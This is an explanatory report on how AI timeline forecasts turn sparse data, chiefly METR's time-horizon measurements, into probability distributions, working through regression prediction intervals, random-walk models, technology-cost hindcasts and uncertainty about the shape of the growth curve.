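# Fitted and subjective probability distributions in AI timeline forecasts built on little data

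## What AI timeline forecasts predict, and the two kinds of distribution behind them

An AI timeline forecast is a set of probabilities for when AI systems will first reach a stated capability, with one probability for each date or period in some range. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance by 2031 and an even chance by 2052. Naming only one year, such as 2040, leaves out how likely the forecaster thinks other years are.

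AI timeline forecasts usually predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, but authors define AGI differently. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a large survey that asked AI researchers about two related events. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to put such machines to work. These answers differ by 69 years within one survey, so a reader comparing two forecasts first has to check that they concern the same event.

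### One forecast in three forms

A predictive distribution assigns probabilities to the possible values of something not yet observed, such as a date or a test score. Forecasters describe the distribution of an unknown date T in three ways. The cumulative curve gives, for each year t, the probability that T falls in or before t. It starts near zero and never goes down. The density is the slope of that curve, or the probability per year, and is highest where the forecaster thinks arrival is most likely. A quantile is the date by which the cumulative curve reaches a given probability, so the 50% quantile is the median.

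Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reviewed several forecasts and converted them to a common format. The figures date from about 2022 and are now out of date, but they show the conversion well. One row below comes from a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to a brain and when someone could afford it. The other comes from Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records in forecasting contests.

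| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2031 | 2052 | after 2100 |
| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2024 | 2043 | 2104 |

The left half of each row shows three points on the cumulative curve, and the right half shows three quantiles of the same curve. Subtracting one point from the next gives the probability between those dates, and dividing by the number of years gives the average density. Samotsvety put 32 percentage points between 2030 and 2050, or 1.6 a year, and 29 points between 2050 and 2100, or about 0.6 a year. Cotra's model leaves 22% for dates after 2100, so its 90% quantile is beyond the table's range. A cumulative curve need not reach 100% at any date, because the event may never happen.

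A few probabilities do not determine a whole distribution, so someone has to fill in the rest. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk and philanthropy, gave more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Epoch AI drew a smooth curve through the 2060 and 2100 figures and ignored the one for 2036. The curve gives a 24% chance by 2030. That is consistent with Karnofsky's "more than 10%" by 2036, but few people would have guessed it from his forecast, and Epoch AI warned that the curve would not capture everything he believed.

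### Fitted and subjective distributions

A fitted distribution is a predictive distribution computed from past data under a stated statistical model, so anyone who uses the same data and model gets the same result. A subjective distribution describes what a person or group believes after weighing analogous cases, arguments and data, and careful people can reach different ones from the same evidence.

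Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) make the same division in *AIA Forecaster*, calling the two kinds statistical and judgmental forecasting. In their example, a firm wants to know whether a property will gain value next year. It can build a statistical model from similar properties and recent prices. Then a news article reports that the foundation of a nearby building is shifting and the building has begun to tilt. This is clearly bad for the property's price, but it is hard to represent as a variable in the model.

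One fitted example from AI uses data from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 207 days since 2019, and that o3, a model OpenAI released in April 2025, had reached 110 minutes. A month of human work, 167 hours, is 91 times as long, or six and a half doublings. If the trend continued, a model would reach that horizon about 3.7 years after o3's release, at the end of 2028.

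One date is not a distribution, however. So Kwa and colleagues disturbed their data at random 10,000 times, extended the trend afresh each time, and collected the dates. The middle 80% ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030, with the centre at mid-2029. (The centre is later than the simple sum because o3 sits above the trend line, and the sum started from o3.)

This report uses Karnofsky's three numbers as its example of a subjective distribution. He had read several of the available models, but he did not use a formula to derive his numbers from them.

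Most published forecasts fall somewhere between these examples. Cotra's model is a calculation, but she had to decide how much weight to give each of its estimates of the computation needed, which run from about 10^24 operations, for what a brain does in a human lifetime, to 10^52, for all of evolution. Two years later she changed some of the inputs and moved her median from 2052 to 2040. Epoch AI lists the original as "model-based" and the update as "judgment-based", although the same model produced both. Another forecast on its model-based list, of when engineers could emulate a whole human brain, simulates thousands of futures from component dates that the author largely chose by judgement. People who forecast by judgement also read the models before choosing their numbers.

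### How METR measures a time horizon

Many recent forecasts are based on the trend in METR's time horizon. Getting from test results to that trend takes two steps, and each step involves a different uncertainty.

In step one, METR finds a horizon for each model. It collects software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer can score, and it pays skilled professionals to do most of them while it times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful human times. The shortest tasks, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a trading simulation with custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours. The AI model then attempts every task, typically eight times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a failure.

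Models pass short tasks more often than long ones. METR therefore draws a smooth falling curve through each model's results, with t for the human time a task takes:

$$p(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The constant β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, because the fraction equals one half when t equals h. METR chooses the h and β under which the observed passes and failures are most likely. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than horizons at 50%.

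The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not, as people often assume, how long an AI can work alone. A model usually finishes a "two-hour" task much faster than a person would. The 50% is an average success rate across tasks, so a model may reliably pass some tasks near its horizon and reliably fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

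In step two, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so equal distances stand for equal multiples, and a straight line means a constant doubling time. Forecasters extend the trend line through these points.

Each point on the chart is itself an estimate, and often an imprecise one. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. A confidence interval is a range for an unknown constant in a statistical model, here the h in the formula. METR computes it by resampling. It draws task families, tasks and attempts at random from those it has, allowing repeats, fits the curve again, and does this many times to see how much h varies. The top of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 is 4.3 times the bottom, a little more than two doublings. At the 131-day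 doubling time that METR measured for models since 2023, that range equals about nine months of progress.

METR soon revised the 320-minute estimate. In March, it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an even less certain estimate for the next Claude model, Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence to set an upper bound. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate from about 14 hours to 8 or 20.

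Part of this error affects all the models. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's measured horizon, which shifts the trend line up without changing its slope much. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope more than any one model's measured horizon.

### Why the data are thin

Testing produces many results but few points on the trend. METR's January 2026 version had 14 models attempt 228 tasks eight times each, which comes to about 25,000 passes and failures. But only 11 of the models were state of the art when they came out, and a trend in the best available AI uses only those. More tasks would make each point more precise, but only new models can add points, and developers release a handful of frontier models (the most capable of their time) a year. Kwa and colleagues suspected that progress had sped up in 2024, but they had little confidence in a separate trend for 2024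 and 2025 because it included only seven models.

METR doesn't measure every release, and one evaluation takes at least a week or two. When METR last updated its list, in May 2026, the recent models without a measured time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

The test also changes while the trend is under way. Once models pass nearly everything on a test, their scores no longer show which model is better. Sarma and colleagues observe that this often happens to leading AI benchmarks within two years of release. Testers then have to add harder material, so old and new scores are not quite comparable. When METR went from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. Most of these changes came from the new mix of tasks and from chance. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165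 days to 131.

METR revised the test again in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes new tasks that would take humans far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe METR's latest evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title ends "and are getting harder to measure".

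A time horizon measured in human minutes can be no more accurate than the human times it is based on, and these are least reliable for the long tasks that matter most for the newest models. In the January version, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. By METR's analysis, 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Replacing them with measured times would be expensive. Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and METR would also have to find a good programmer who was free for a month.

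The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a fixed relation between human time and difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbed steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and cover the same distance on METR's chart. If Fithian is right, some of the fast growth on the chart comes from models crossing this easier range, and more test runs on the same tasks would not remove the effect.

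Finally, the target lies beyond the data. The longest tasks in the January version take people about 30 hours, and METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable on that version. A month of work is 167 hours. AGI is even harder to place, because a forecaster who wants to use the trend must first decide what horizon would count as AGI. There is no agreed answer, and the data don't provide one.

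### What an interval covers

Kwa and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The interval describes parameter uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the constants of a curve whose shape is assumed. Here the curve is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and the uncertain constant is its slope.

A prediction interval is a range for a future observation, such as the horizon of a model released next spring. It accounts for both uncertainty about the trend line and the scatter of individual models around it, so it is wider than the confidence interval for the line at the same date. That scatter can be large. Kwa and colleagues calculated that chance alone would put a model as far above the long-run trend as o3 about six times in a thousand.

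Kwa and colleagues' 80% range for one-month AI, mid-2028 to mid-2030, covers the dates when their refitted lines reach 167 hours. (The paper's introduction gives mid-2031 as the later end.) The range mostly reflects parameter uncertainty. It leaves out curve uncertainty, which is doubt about which shape of curve is right or whether the past pattern will hold. Kwa and colleagues say that most of their uncertainty comes from possible changes in the trend and doubts about how well the test tasks represent real work. If progress continues at the faster pace of 2024 and 2025, their median date moves to 2027 or even late 2026. That is a shift of about two years, as much as the full width of the 80% range.

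A person's credence in a claim is how strongly they believe it, on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher may fit a distribution that gives a probability of 0.5 to one-month AI arriving by mid-2029, but hold a credence of 0.3 that it will arrive by then, because she expects the trend to slow.

In November 2026, after 11 weeks examining how fast Anthropic's models were improving, METR published two ranges that differ in this way, though for a rate of progress rather than a date. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that an index of test scores showed progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was that the rate was close to double, and possibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one. METR cautioned, among other things, that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may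 exaggerate the gain, and that the earlier rate may have been unusually low. Outsiders cannot retrace how METR weighed all this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

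## Fitting a distribution to a short trend

Linear regression can turn a list of AI models' release dates and time horizons into a probability distribution for the arrival date of AI with a one-month time horizon. The standard formula widens the forecast when there are few data points. But it assumes that the trend is a straight line and that the scatter around it is independent and normally distributed with constant variance, and five points are too few to confirm these assumptions.

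### From a trend line to a prediction interval

The forecaster starts by taking logarithms of the horizons, which turns steady doubling into a straight line. Base 2 is convenient because each unit is one doubling, so 64 minutes becomes 6 and 128 minutes becomes 7. Taking logarithms also makes an error of a factor of two count the same at four minutes as at four hours.

Regression fits a line y = a + bx, where x is a model's release date in days and y is the base-2 logarithm of its horizon. It chooses a and b to minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The slope b is in doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/b days.

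The points will not lie exactly on the line. Their typical distance from it is the scatter s:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{n-2}}$$

Here ŷ is the height of the line at each date, and n is the number of points. The formula divides the sum by n − 2 because a line can always pass through two points, so two points alone give no information about scatter. Five points leave only three pieces of information for estimating s.

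The prediction interval for a new model released on date x₀ is then

$$\hat{y}(x_0) \;\pm\; t_{n-2}\; s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x_0-\bar{x})^2}{S_{xx}}}$$

where x̄ is the average release date in the data and Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the release dates from that average.

The 1 under the root covers the new model's scatter around the line, which would remain even if the forecaster knew the line exactly. The 1/n covers uncertainty about the line's height and shrinks as points are added. The last term covers uncertainty about the slope. An error in the slope has no effect at the average date, but its effect grows with distance from that date in either direction. Points spread over a long period make Sxx large and the slope estimate more precise. Dropping the 1 gives the confidence interval for the trend line.

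The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. The heavier tails allow for the possibility that s, which is itself an estimate, may be too small. For a 95% interval, the multiplier is 1.96 when data are plentiful, 2.26 with 11 points, 3.18 with five, 4.30 with four and 12.7 with three.

All this assumes that the deviations are independent of one another, about equally large at all dates, and roughly normal on the logarithmic scale.

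### Five models and one line

The table below applies the method to five models from METR's January 2026 results. Each release date is the date the developer announced the model.

| Model | Released | Days after GPT-4 | Horizon (minutes) | Height of the line (minutes) | Deviation (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.3 | +0.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 713 | 60 | 87 | −0.53 |
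| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 764 | 121 | 110 | +0.14 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 877 | 214 | 184 | +0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 986 | 320 | 303 | +0.08 |

The slope is 0.00662 doublings a day, or one doubling every 151 days (95% confidence interval: 124 to 193 days). The scatter s is 0.35 doublings, so a typical model is above or below the line by a factor of about 1.3.

These five models are an illustration and make up fewer than half of the 11 record-setting models in METR's January version. METR's own estimate of the doubling time was 131 days since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161, and 89 days since 2024. Dror Poleg, who charts METR's results on his website, reports METR's later fitted values as about 129 days since 2023 and 188 days since the start of the series. The doubling time in the worked example falls between the recent figures and the long-run one.

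The target is a horizon of 167 hours, or one month of work, which Kwa and colleagues chose for two reasons. Richard Ngo, a writer on AI forecasting, had argued that an AI able to outperform most experts who are given a month for a task would exceed human performance at work such as writing large applications and founding companies. New employees also take about a month to become useful, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn how an organisation works. Kwa and colleagues warn that their forecast covers only software tasks, whereas Ngo meant all kinds of work.

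The target is 10,020 minutes, or 13.29 on the base-2 log scale, which is almost five doublings above Claude Opus 4.5. The line reaches this target in late December 2027.

For a model released on that day, the terms under the root are 1, 0.2 and 1.94. The third term, which reflects uncertainty about the slope, makes up more than 60% of the total, although the forecast reaches only two years past the last data point. Multiplying the root by s and by 3.18 gives a margin of 1.96 doublings either way, or a factor of 3.9. The 95% prediction interval for the model's horizon is about 43 to 650 hours. The confidence interval for the line at the same date is narrower, about 54 to 513 hours.

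### From a level to a date

That interval is for the horizon on a fixed date, whereas a timeline forecast gives the date for a fixed horizon. The interval for the date can be found by plotting the upper and lower bounds of the prediction interval against time and seeing when each reaches 167 hours. The upper bound does so in April 2027 and the lower bound in December 2028, so the 95% interval for the date runs between those months. The trend line reaches 167 hours in late December 2027, which is the central estimate.

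The interval for the date extends eight months before the central date and twelve months after it, although the interval for the level was symmetrical on the logarithmic scale. The upper bound on the level rises more steeply than the trend line, while the lower bound rises more gently and takes longer to reach the target. The wait equals the remaining distance to the target divided by the rate of progress, so it falls by 17% if progress is 20% faster than expected but grows by 25% if progress is 20% slower. The interval for the doubling time is asymmetrical for the same reason, extending 27 days below the central estimate and 42 days above it.

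Repeating the calculation with other multipliers gives the whole distribution. The probability that a model released on a given day would reach 167 hours is below 1% at the end of 2026, 6% in mid-2027, 50% in late December 2027 and 92% in mid-2028. The 80% interval runs from August 2027 to June 2028.

These probabilities are for a model released on that day. The first model to reach the target could come earlier, if one of the several models developers release is well above the trend line, or later, if no developer releases a frontier model on the day the line reaches the target. With a few frontier releases a year, either effect could move the date by some months.

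### How much depends on GPT-4

Without GPT-4, the fit to the four 2025 models gives a doubling time of 120 days and a central date in mid-2027, six months earlier than before. Removing this one point out of five widens the 95% interval from 20 months to more than ten years (mid-2026 to late 2036).

The scatter has hardly changed, at 0.34 doublings. The multiplier has risen from 3.18 to 4.30, but the interval is wider mostly because Sxx has fallen by a factor of more than 13. The four remaining models came out within nine months of each other, which is too short a period to estimate a slope precisely. The 95% interval for the doubling time is now 66 to 687 days. A 97% interval for the crossing date would have no upper limit, because the matching interval for the slope includes zero, and a flat trend never reaches the target.

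GPT-4 accounts for 74% of Sxx in the five-point fit. A point that far from the others pulls the line towards itself, so GPT-4's small deviation of 0.09 doublings is not evidence that the line describes the period well. The five-point interval is narrower because the calculation assumes a constant doubling time from March 2023 to November 2025, but the fit has no data points in the 713 days between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to test that assumption. Other curve shapes and start dates would give different results.

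GPT-4's horizon may be a poor guide to how quickly a model gets from five hours to 167. In the reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian, tasks that take humans about 30 minutes were barely more difficult for AI models than tasks that take about 2 minutes. The horizon doubled 4.1 times from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about three of those doublings fell within that range. If they were easy to achieve, a slope based on them may be too steep for later doublings. But the four later models are all past that range, and the horizon doubled faster across them, which suggests the opposite.

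### Errors in the points themselves

The regression treats each horizon as exact, but METR's estimates are uncertain. Their 95% intervals are 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4, 32 to 106 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 74 to 201 for o3 and 117 to 480 for GPT-5. On the logarithmic scale, these and the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 imply standard errors of 0.37 to 0.54 doublings, all larger than the scatter of 0.35 around the line.

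That looks odd, since the scatter should include both measurement error and any real differences between models. It could be luck, because three pieces of information are too few to estimate scatter precisely. A better explanation is that the models share part of their error, because METR gave them the same tasks. The scatter around the regression line reflects only errors that differ from one model to the next. An error common to all five moves the crossing date without widening the interval.

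Errors that affect only the newest models are more troublesome, because they change the slope of the fitted line. In its March 2026 note, METR describes one likely source of such errors. It has probably overestimated the times of the tasks with the longest recorded times, since the highest values in noisy data are usually too high, and this inflates the horizons of the strongest models. One rough correction lowered frontier horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. When METR corrected its curve-fitting mistake, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. If the horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were 20% lower, the central date would move from late December 2027 to early March 2028.

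Many forecasters resample the data instead of using the textbook formula. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on how coding agents affect the software business, fits lines to METR's 50% and 80% horizons and extends them to a workday, a week, a month and a year of 2,000 hours. It resamples the models 10,000 times and reports the middle 90% of the resulting paths and crossing dates. The paper notes that these bands leave out uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks. Kwa and colleagues resampled tasks and test runs as well as models, and multiplied task lengths by random factors.

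Resampling works poorly with very few points. With the five models here, about a third of the random draws would contain no GPT-4, so the results would mix two quite different forecasts, one with GPT-4 and one without, in proportions set by chance. The crossing dates of the refitted lines also omit the scatter of the next model around the line, which is the term 1 in the formula above.

### When deviations persist

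Regression treats every deviation from the trend line as temporary. If a developer discovers a training method that puts its next model one doubling above the line, the regression still predicts that the following model will fall back to the line, even though the developer can use the method again.

A forecast of solar power costs shows the same behaviour. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) fitted trend lines to the costs of 62 technologies. Solar costs had been rising for a few years when the data ended in 2009, partly because materials had become more expensive. The solar forecast for the following year therefore dropped sharply from the last observed cost to the trend line.

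Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use a random walk with drift instead:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, μ is its average yearly change (the drift) and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each year starts from where the previous one ended, so each shock has a lasting effect. The forecast starts from the latest value and continues at the average past rate. Farmer and Lafond need only the first and last values to estimate that rate from m yearly changes, because the values in between cancel out.

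An error in a forecast τ years ahead has two sources. One is the shocks that will arrive in the meantime. There will be τ of them, each with variance K², and together they contribute K²τ. The other is the error in the estimated drift, which has variance K²/m. The forecaster repeats that error every year, so after τ years it has contributed K²τ²/m. K is unknown too, and its estimate K̂ may be off when m is small. The expected squared error, in units of K̂², is

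$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

and the errors follow a Student-t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom.

With five yearly changes, the bracket equals 1.2 after one year, 10 after five years and 100 after twenty. Future shocks are the larger source of uncertainty until the forecast extends as far ahead as the data extend back. At that point the two sources are equal, and beyond it the error in the drift is larger. Regression has a similar term for the slope but no τ, so a forecaster who used it and knew the slope exactly would be equally sure about next year and the year 2100.

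Applied to the five METR models, with an adjustment for the uneven gaps between releases, the random walk gives a central date of mid-December 2027, almost the same as the regression's. Its 95% interval runs from August 2026 to about 2050. Even its 80% interval, January 2027 to August 2030, is more than four times as wide as the regression's.

Most of that width comes from one pair of models. The horizon doubled in the 51 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. A random walk can produce such a jump only with large shocks, so this gap accounts for 92% of the estimated variance. Without Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 95% interval shrinks to May 2027–November 2028, slightly narrower than the regression's. METR's intervals for the two models overlap, so part of the jump may be measurement error. The later end of the forecast depends almost entirely on how volatile the series is, and five points are too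 few to show this.

### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond had the same problem, because many of their cost series were only 15 or 20 years long. So they tested one method on many technologies at once, using hindcasts, which are forecasts made with only the data available at some past date and then compared with what happened next.

They began with 66 series covering chemicals, energy, computer hardware, household goods, food and DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each one they took six consecutive years of data (five yearly changes), forecast the cost in every later year up to 20 years ahead, then moved the window forward by a year and repeated the process. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each forecast error by K̂ so that errors could be compared across products as different as milk and transistors.

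The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but they were too large throughout. Average squared errors were about twice what independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond concluded that a good or bad year tends to carry over into the next, and they added a term for this:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$$

The constant θ is the share of last year's shock v that returns this year. With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the observed ones at nearly every forecast distance, and the errors approximately followed the Student-t distribution. Setting θ to this value widens a long-range forecast interval by about 40%.

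The value of 0.63 is somewhat suspect because Farmer and Lafond chose it to fit the errors. Their estimates of θ from the individual series averaged only 0.25, and they rejected that value in tests as too low to explain the errors. Something besides carry-over may be making forecasts worse. Farmer and Lafond say their series are too short to show whether the model is correctly specified.

Even so, the hindcast errors include those caused by trends changing course, as some of the 53 did during the period, which a regression on one series cannot provide. Errors fell as the window of past data grew from 4 yearly changes to 16. Progress showed no significant tendency to be slower or faster than forecast up to 11 years ahead, but it was somewhat slower at longer distances.

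Farmer and Lafond's method gives cautious forecasts even when the record is good. Their solar panel data covered 33 yearly changes in cost, with an average fall of about 10% a year, but they still gave a probability of roughly 5% that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

### Using effort in place of time

Progress may depend on the amount of work done and only appear to depend on time. An experience curve applies this idea to costs by assuming that each doubling of cumulative production lowers the unit cost by the same percentage. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compares this rule with a simple time trend using hindcasts on 51 technologies.

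The experience curves did only slightly better, even though Lafond and colleagues supplied the true later production figures, which nobody making a real forecast would have had. The two methods also tended to miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

This is because cumulative production grew at a nearly constant percentage rate, since a running total smooths out good and bad years. When growth is constant, a rule based on production and a rule based on dates give the same forecast, and their error formulas agree too. Experience curves have an advantage when production growth has been erratic, because the uneven growth makes it easier to estimate how strongly cost responds to production.

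Someone forecasting AI could likewise replace release dates with the amount of computation used to train each model. If computation had grown at a steady rate, the two approaches would fit the past data about equally well, and the forecaster would also have to predict future computation. The switch would matter if that growth were about to change. Kwa and colleagues mention that limits on computation could slow the time-horizon trend. A forecaster who fits a line to computation instead of dates can account for such a limit before the slowdown appears in the data, provided that computation drives progress.

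### Do AI records resemble falling costs?

The METR forecast is easier than the hindcasts in one respect. It extends about two years beyond 2.7 years of data, while Farmer and Lafond forecast up to 20 years beyond a six-year window. In most other respects the two are hard to compare.

The fastest series in Farmer and Lafond's set, DNA sequencing, became about 57% cheaper each year. On the five-model line, time horizons grow more than fivefold a year, twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. Farmer and Lafond found that faster technologies were also more erratic, and they fitted two curves to that relationship. Extended to METR's rate, one curve implies a typical yearly shock of a factor of about two, and the other implies 3.6. The five METR points also give about two, but without Claude 3.7 Sonnet they give 1.15, which would make AI steadier than transistors while improving more than three times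 as fast. That is a reason to distrust the narrow version of the random-walk interval, though it depends on extending a curve well past its data.

The numbers also measure different things. Farmer and Lafond call electricity a favourable case because a kilowatt-hour is the same in every decade. Television sets, also in their data, improved so much that the price per set is less comparable over time. A time horizon depends on which tasks METR has collected and how long people took over them. If the resulting measurement error makes one model's horizon too low, progress seems slow just before that model and fast just after, as happened around Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Carry-over in cost data usually goes the other way, with good years following good years, so a value of θ estimated from chemicals and solar panels may have the wrong sign for AI test results.

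The cost series also have one value for every year, whereas METR measures some models long after release and skips others. Forecasters then usually keep only the models that set a record, as Poleg does by plotting the highest horizon reached so far. Unlike a random walk, the resulting series can rise or stay flat but never fall.

Selection affects the older data too. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. Lafond and colleagues warn that their series, taken from published studies of experience curves, are probably a biased sample. Hindcasts on technologies that kept improving are likely to understate the chance that a new trend stalls. METR's trend is well known because it has been steep, so it has been selected in a similar way.

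A deviation from the trend lasts in a random walk but not in a regression, and AI progress probably includes both kinds. Measurement errors that differ between AI models should mostly disappear at the next measurement, while a real advance in training should last because later developers can build on it. An interval that ends in December 2028 is therefore probably too narrow, even if the trend stays exponential. One that extends to 2050 is probably too wide, because some measurement error has been counted as real volatility. To separate measurement error from real volatility, a forecaster would need more AI models, repeated measurements of the same ones on fresh tasks, or a judgement about how much of the scatter is real.

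## Allowing for the wrong curve

The regression and the random walk both assume that the time horizon keeps multiplying at a constant average rate, so their prediction intervals leave out uncertainty about the shape of the curve. If the true path bends, more data points can narrow the interval around the wrong date.

A forecaster can allow for choosing the wrong curve by fitting several curves and giving each one a probability. Choosing the probabilities is the hard part, because curves that fit the past data similarly well can give forecasts that differ by years.

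### The main alternatives

Let H(t) be the time horizon at time t after some start date. Exponential growth gives the straight line already used, log₂ H(t) = a + bt.

Superexponential growth covers any curve whose doubling time shrinks. A simple version adds a squared term:

$$\log_2 H(t) = a + bt + ct^2$$

If c is positive, doublings keep getting faster, but the horizon is finite at every date. Another version makes each doubling take a fixed fraction d of the time the previous one took:

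$$H(t) = H_0\left(1-\frac{(1-d)\,t}{T}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln d}$$

Here H₀ is the starting horizon and T is the length of the first doubling. With d = 0.9, the doublings take T, 0.9T, 0.81T and so on. Infinitely many doublings take only 10T in total, so the horizon becomes infinite after 10T. In general, this happens after T/(1 − d).

A saturating curve rises towards a ceiling γ:

$$H(t)=\frac{\gamma}{1+e^{-\delta(t-t^*)}}$$

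The date t* is the inflection point, when the horizon reaches half the ceiling and the gain per month starts to shrink. Well before t*, the curve is almost exactly exponential, so early data provide little information about where the ceiling is.

A broken trend is two exponentials joined at a date k. The logarithm rises with slope b₁ before k and slope b₂ after it.

### Moss's reanalysis of METR's data

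Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted several of these shapes to the same METR results. He used an item response model, a tool from educational testing. Exam questions differ in difficulty, so a student's raw score depends partly on which questions happened to be on the exam. The model separates the two by estimating every student's ability and every question's difficulty together. For AI models and METR's tasks, it is

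$$P(\text{model } m \text{ passes task } i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_m-b_i)}}$$

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, plus a random amount for each task, since two one-hour tasks need not be equally hard. METR's own method has no such term.

Moss then modelled ability as a function of release date and tried four shapes for the curve: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve. Ability is on a logarithmic scale, so the straight line means exponential growth in the time horizon. The analysis is Bayesian, so it starts from prior probabilities for the unknown constants and updates them on the data. If the shape and the prior are right, each 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the unknown date.

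All four shapes fitted about equally well. Moss scored them by leaving out one result at a time and adding up the log probabilities that each fitted curve gave to the missing results. The best and worst totals were about 6 points apart, which is a tiny difference per result in a dataset this size. But this kind of score mostly tests how well a curve fills gaps between known results, and a forecast has to go beyond the latest result.

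The forecasts were much further apart. The table gives the mean date and 95% credible interval for two horizons at 50% success. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has associated the longer horizon, 125 years, with AI that can fully automate coding.

| Shape of the ability trend | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
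| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The linear and quadratic intervals for 125 years overlap by only nine months. A reader who saw only one interval could not tell from it what the other curve predicts.

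A METR researcher replied that METR's data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, whereas Moss had used only the newer version of the test. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly steepening power law would fit the whole period best. Moss refitted all four shapes to the combined data. The scores were now within about 3 points of each other, but the trend had a visible kink around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, which no single smooth curve captured well.

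Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, later fitted a trend with a break in early 2024, after which ability rose more than seven times as fast. When he combined this broken trend with the straight line to get the best predictions, the broken trend received 64% of the weight. He called this a lean towards the broken trend, since the two fitted almost equally well.

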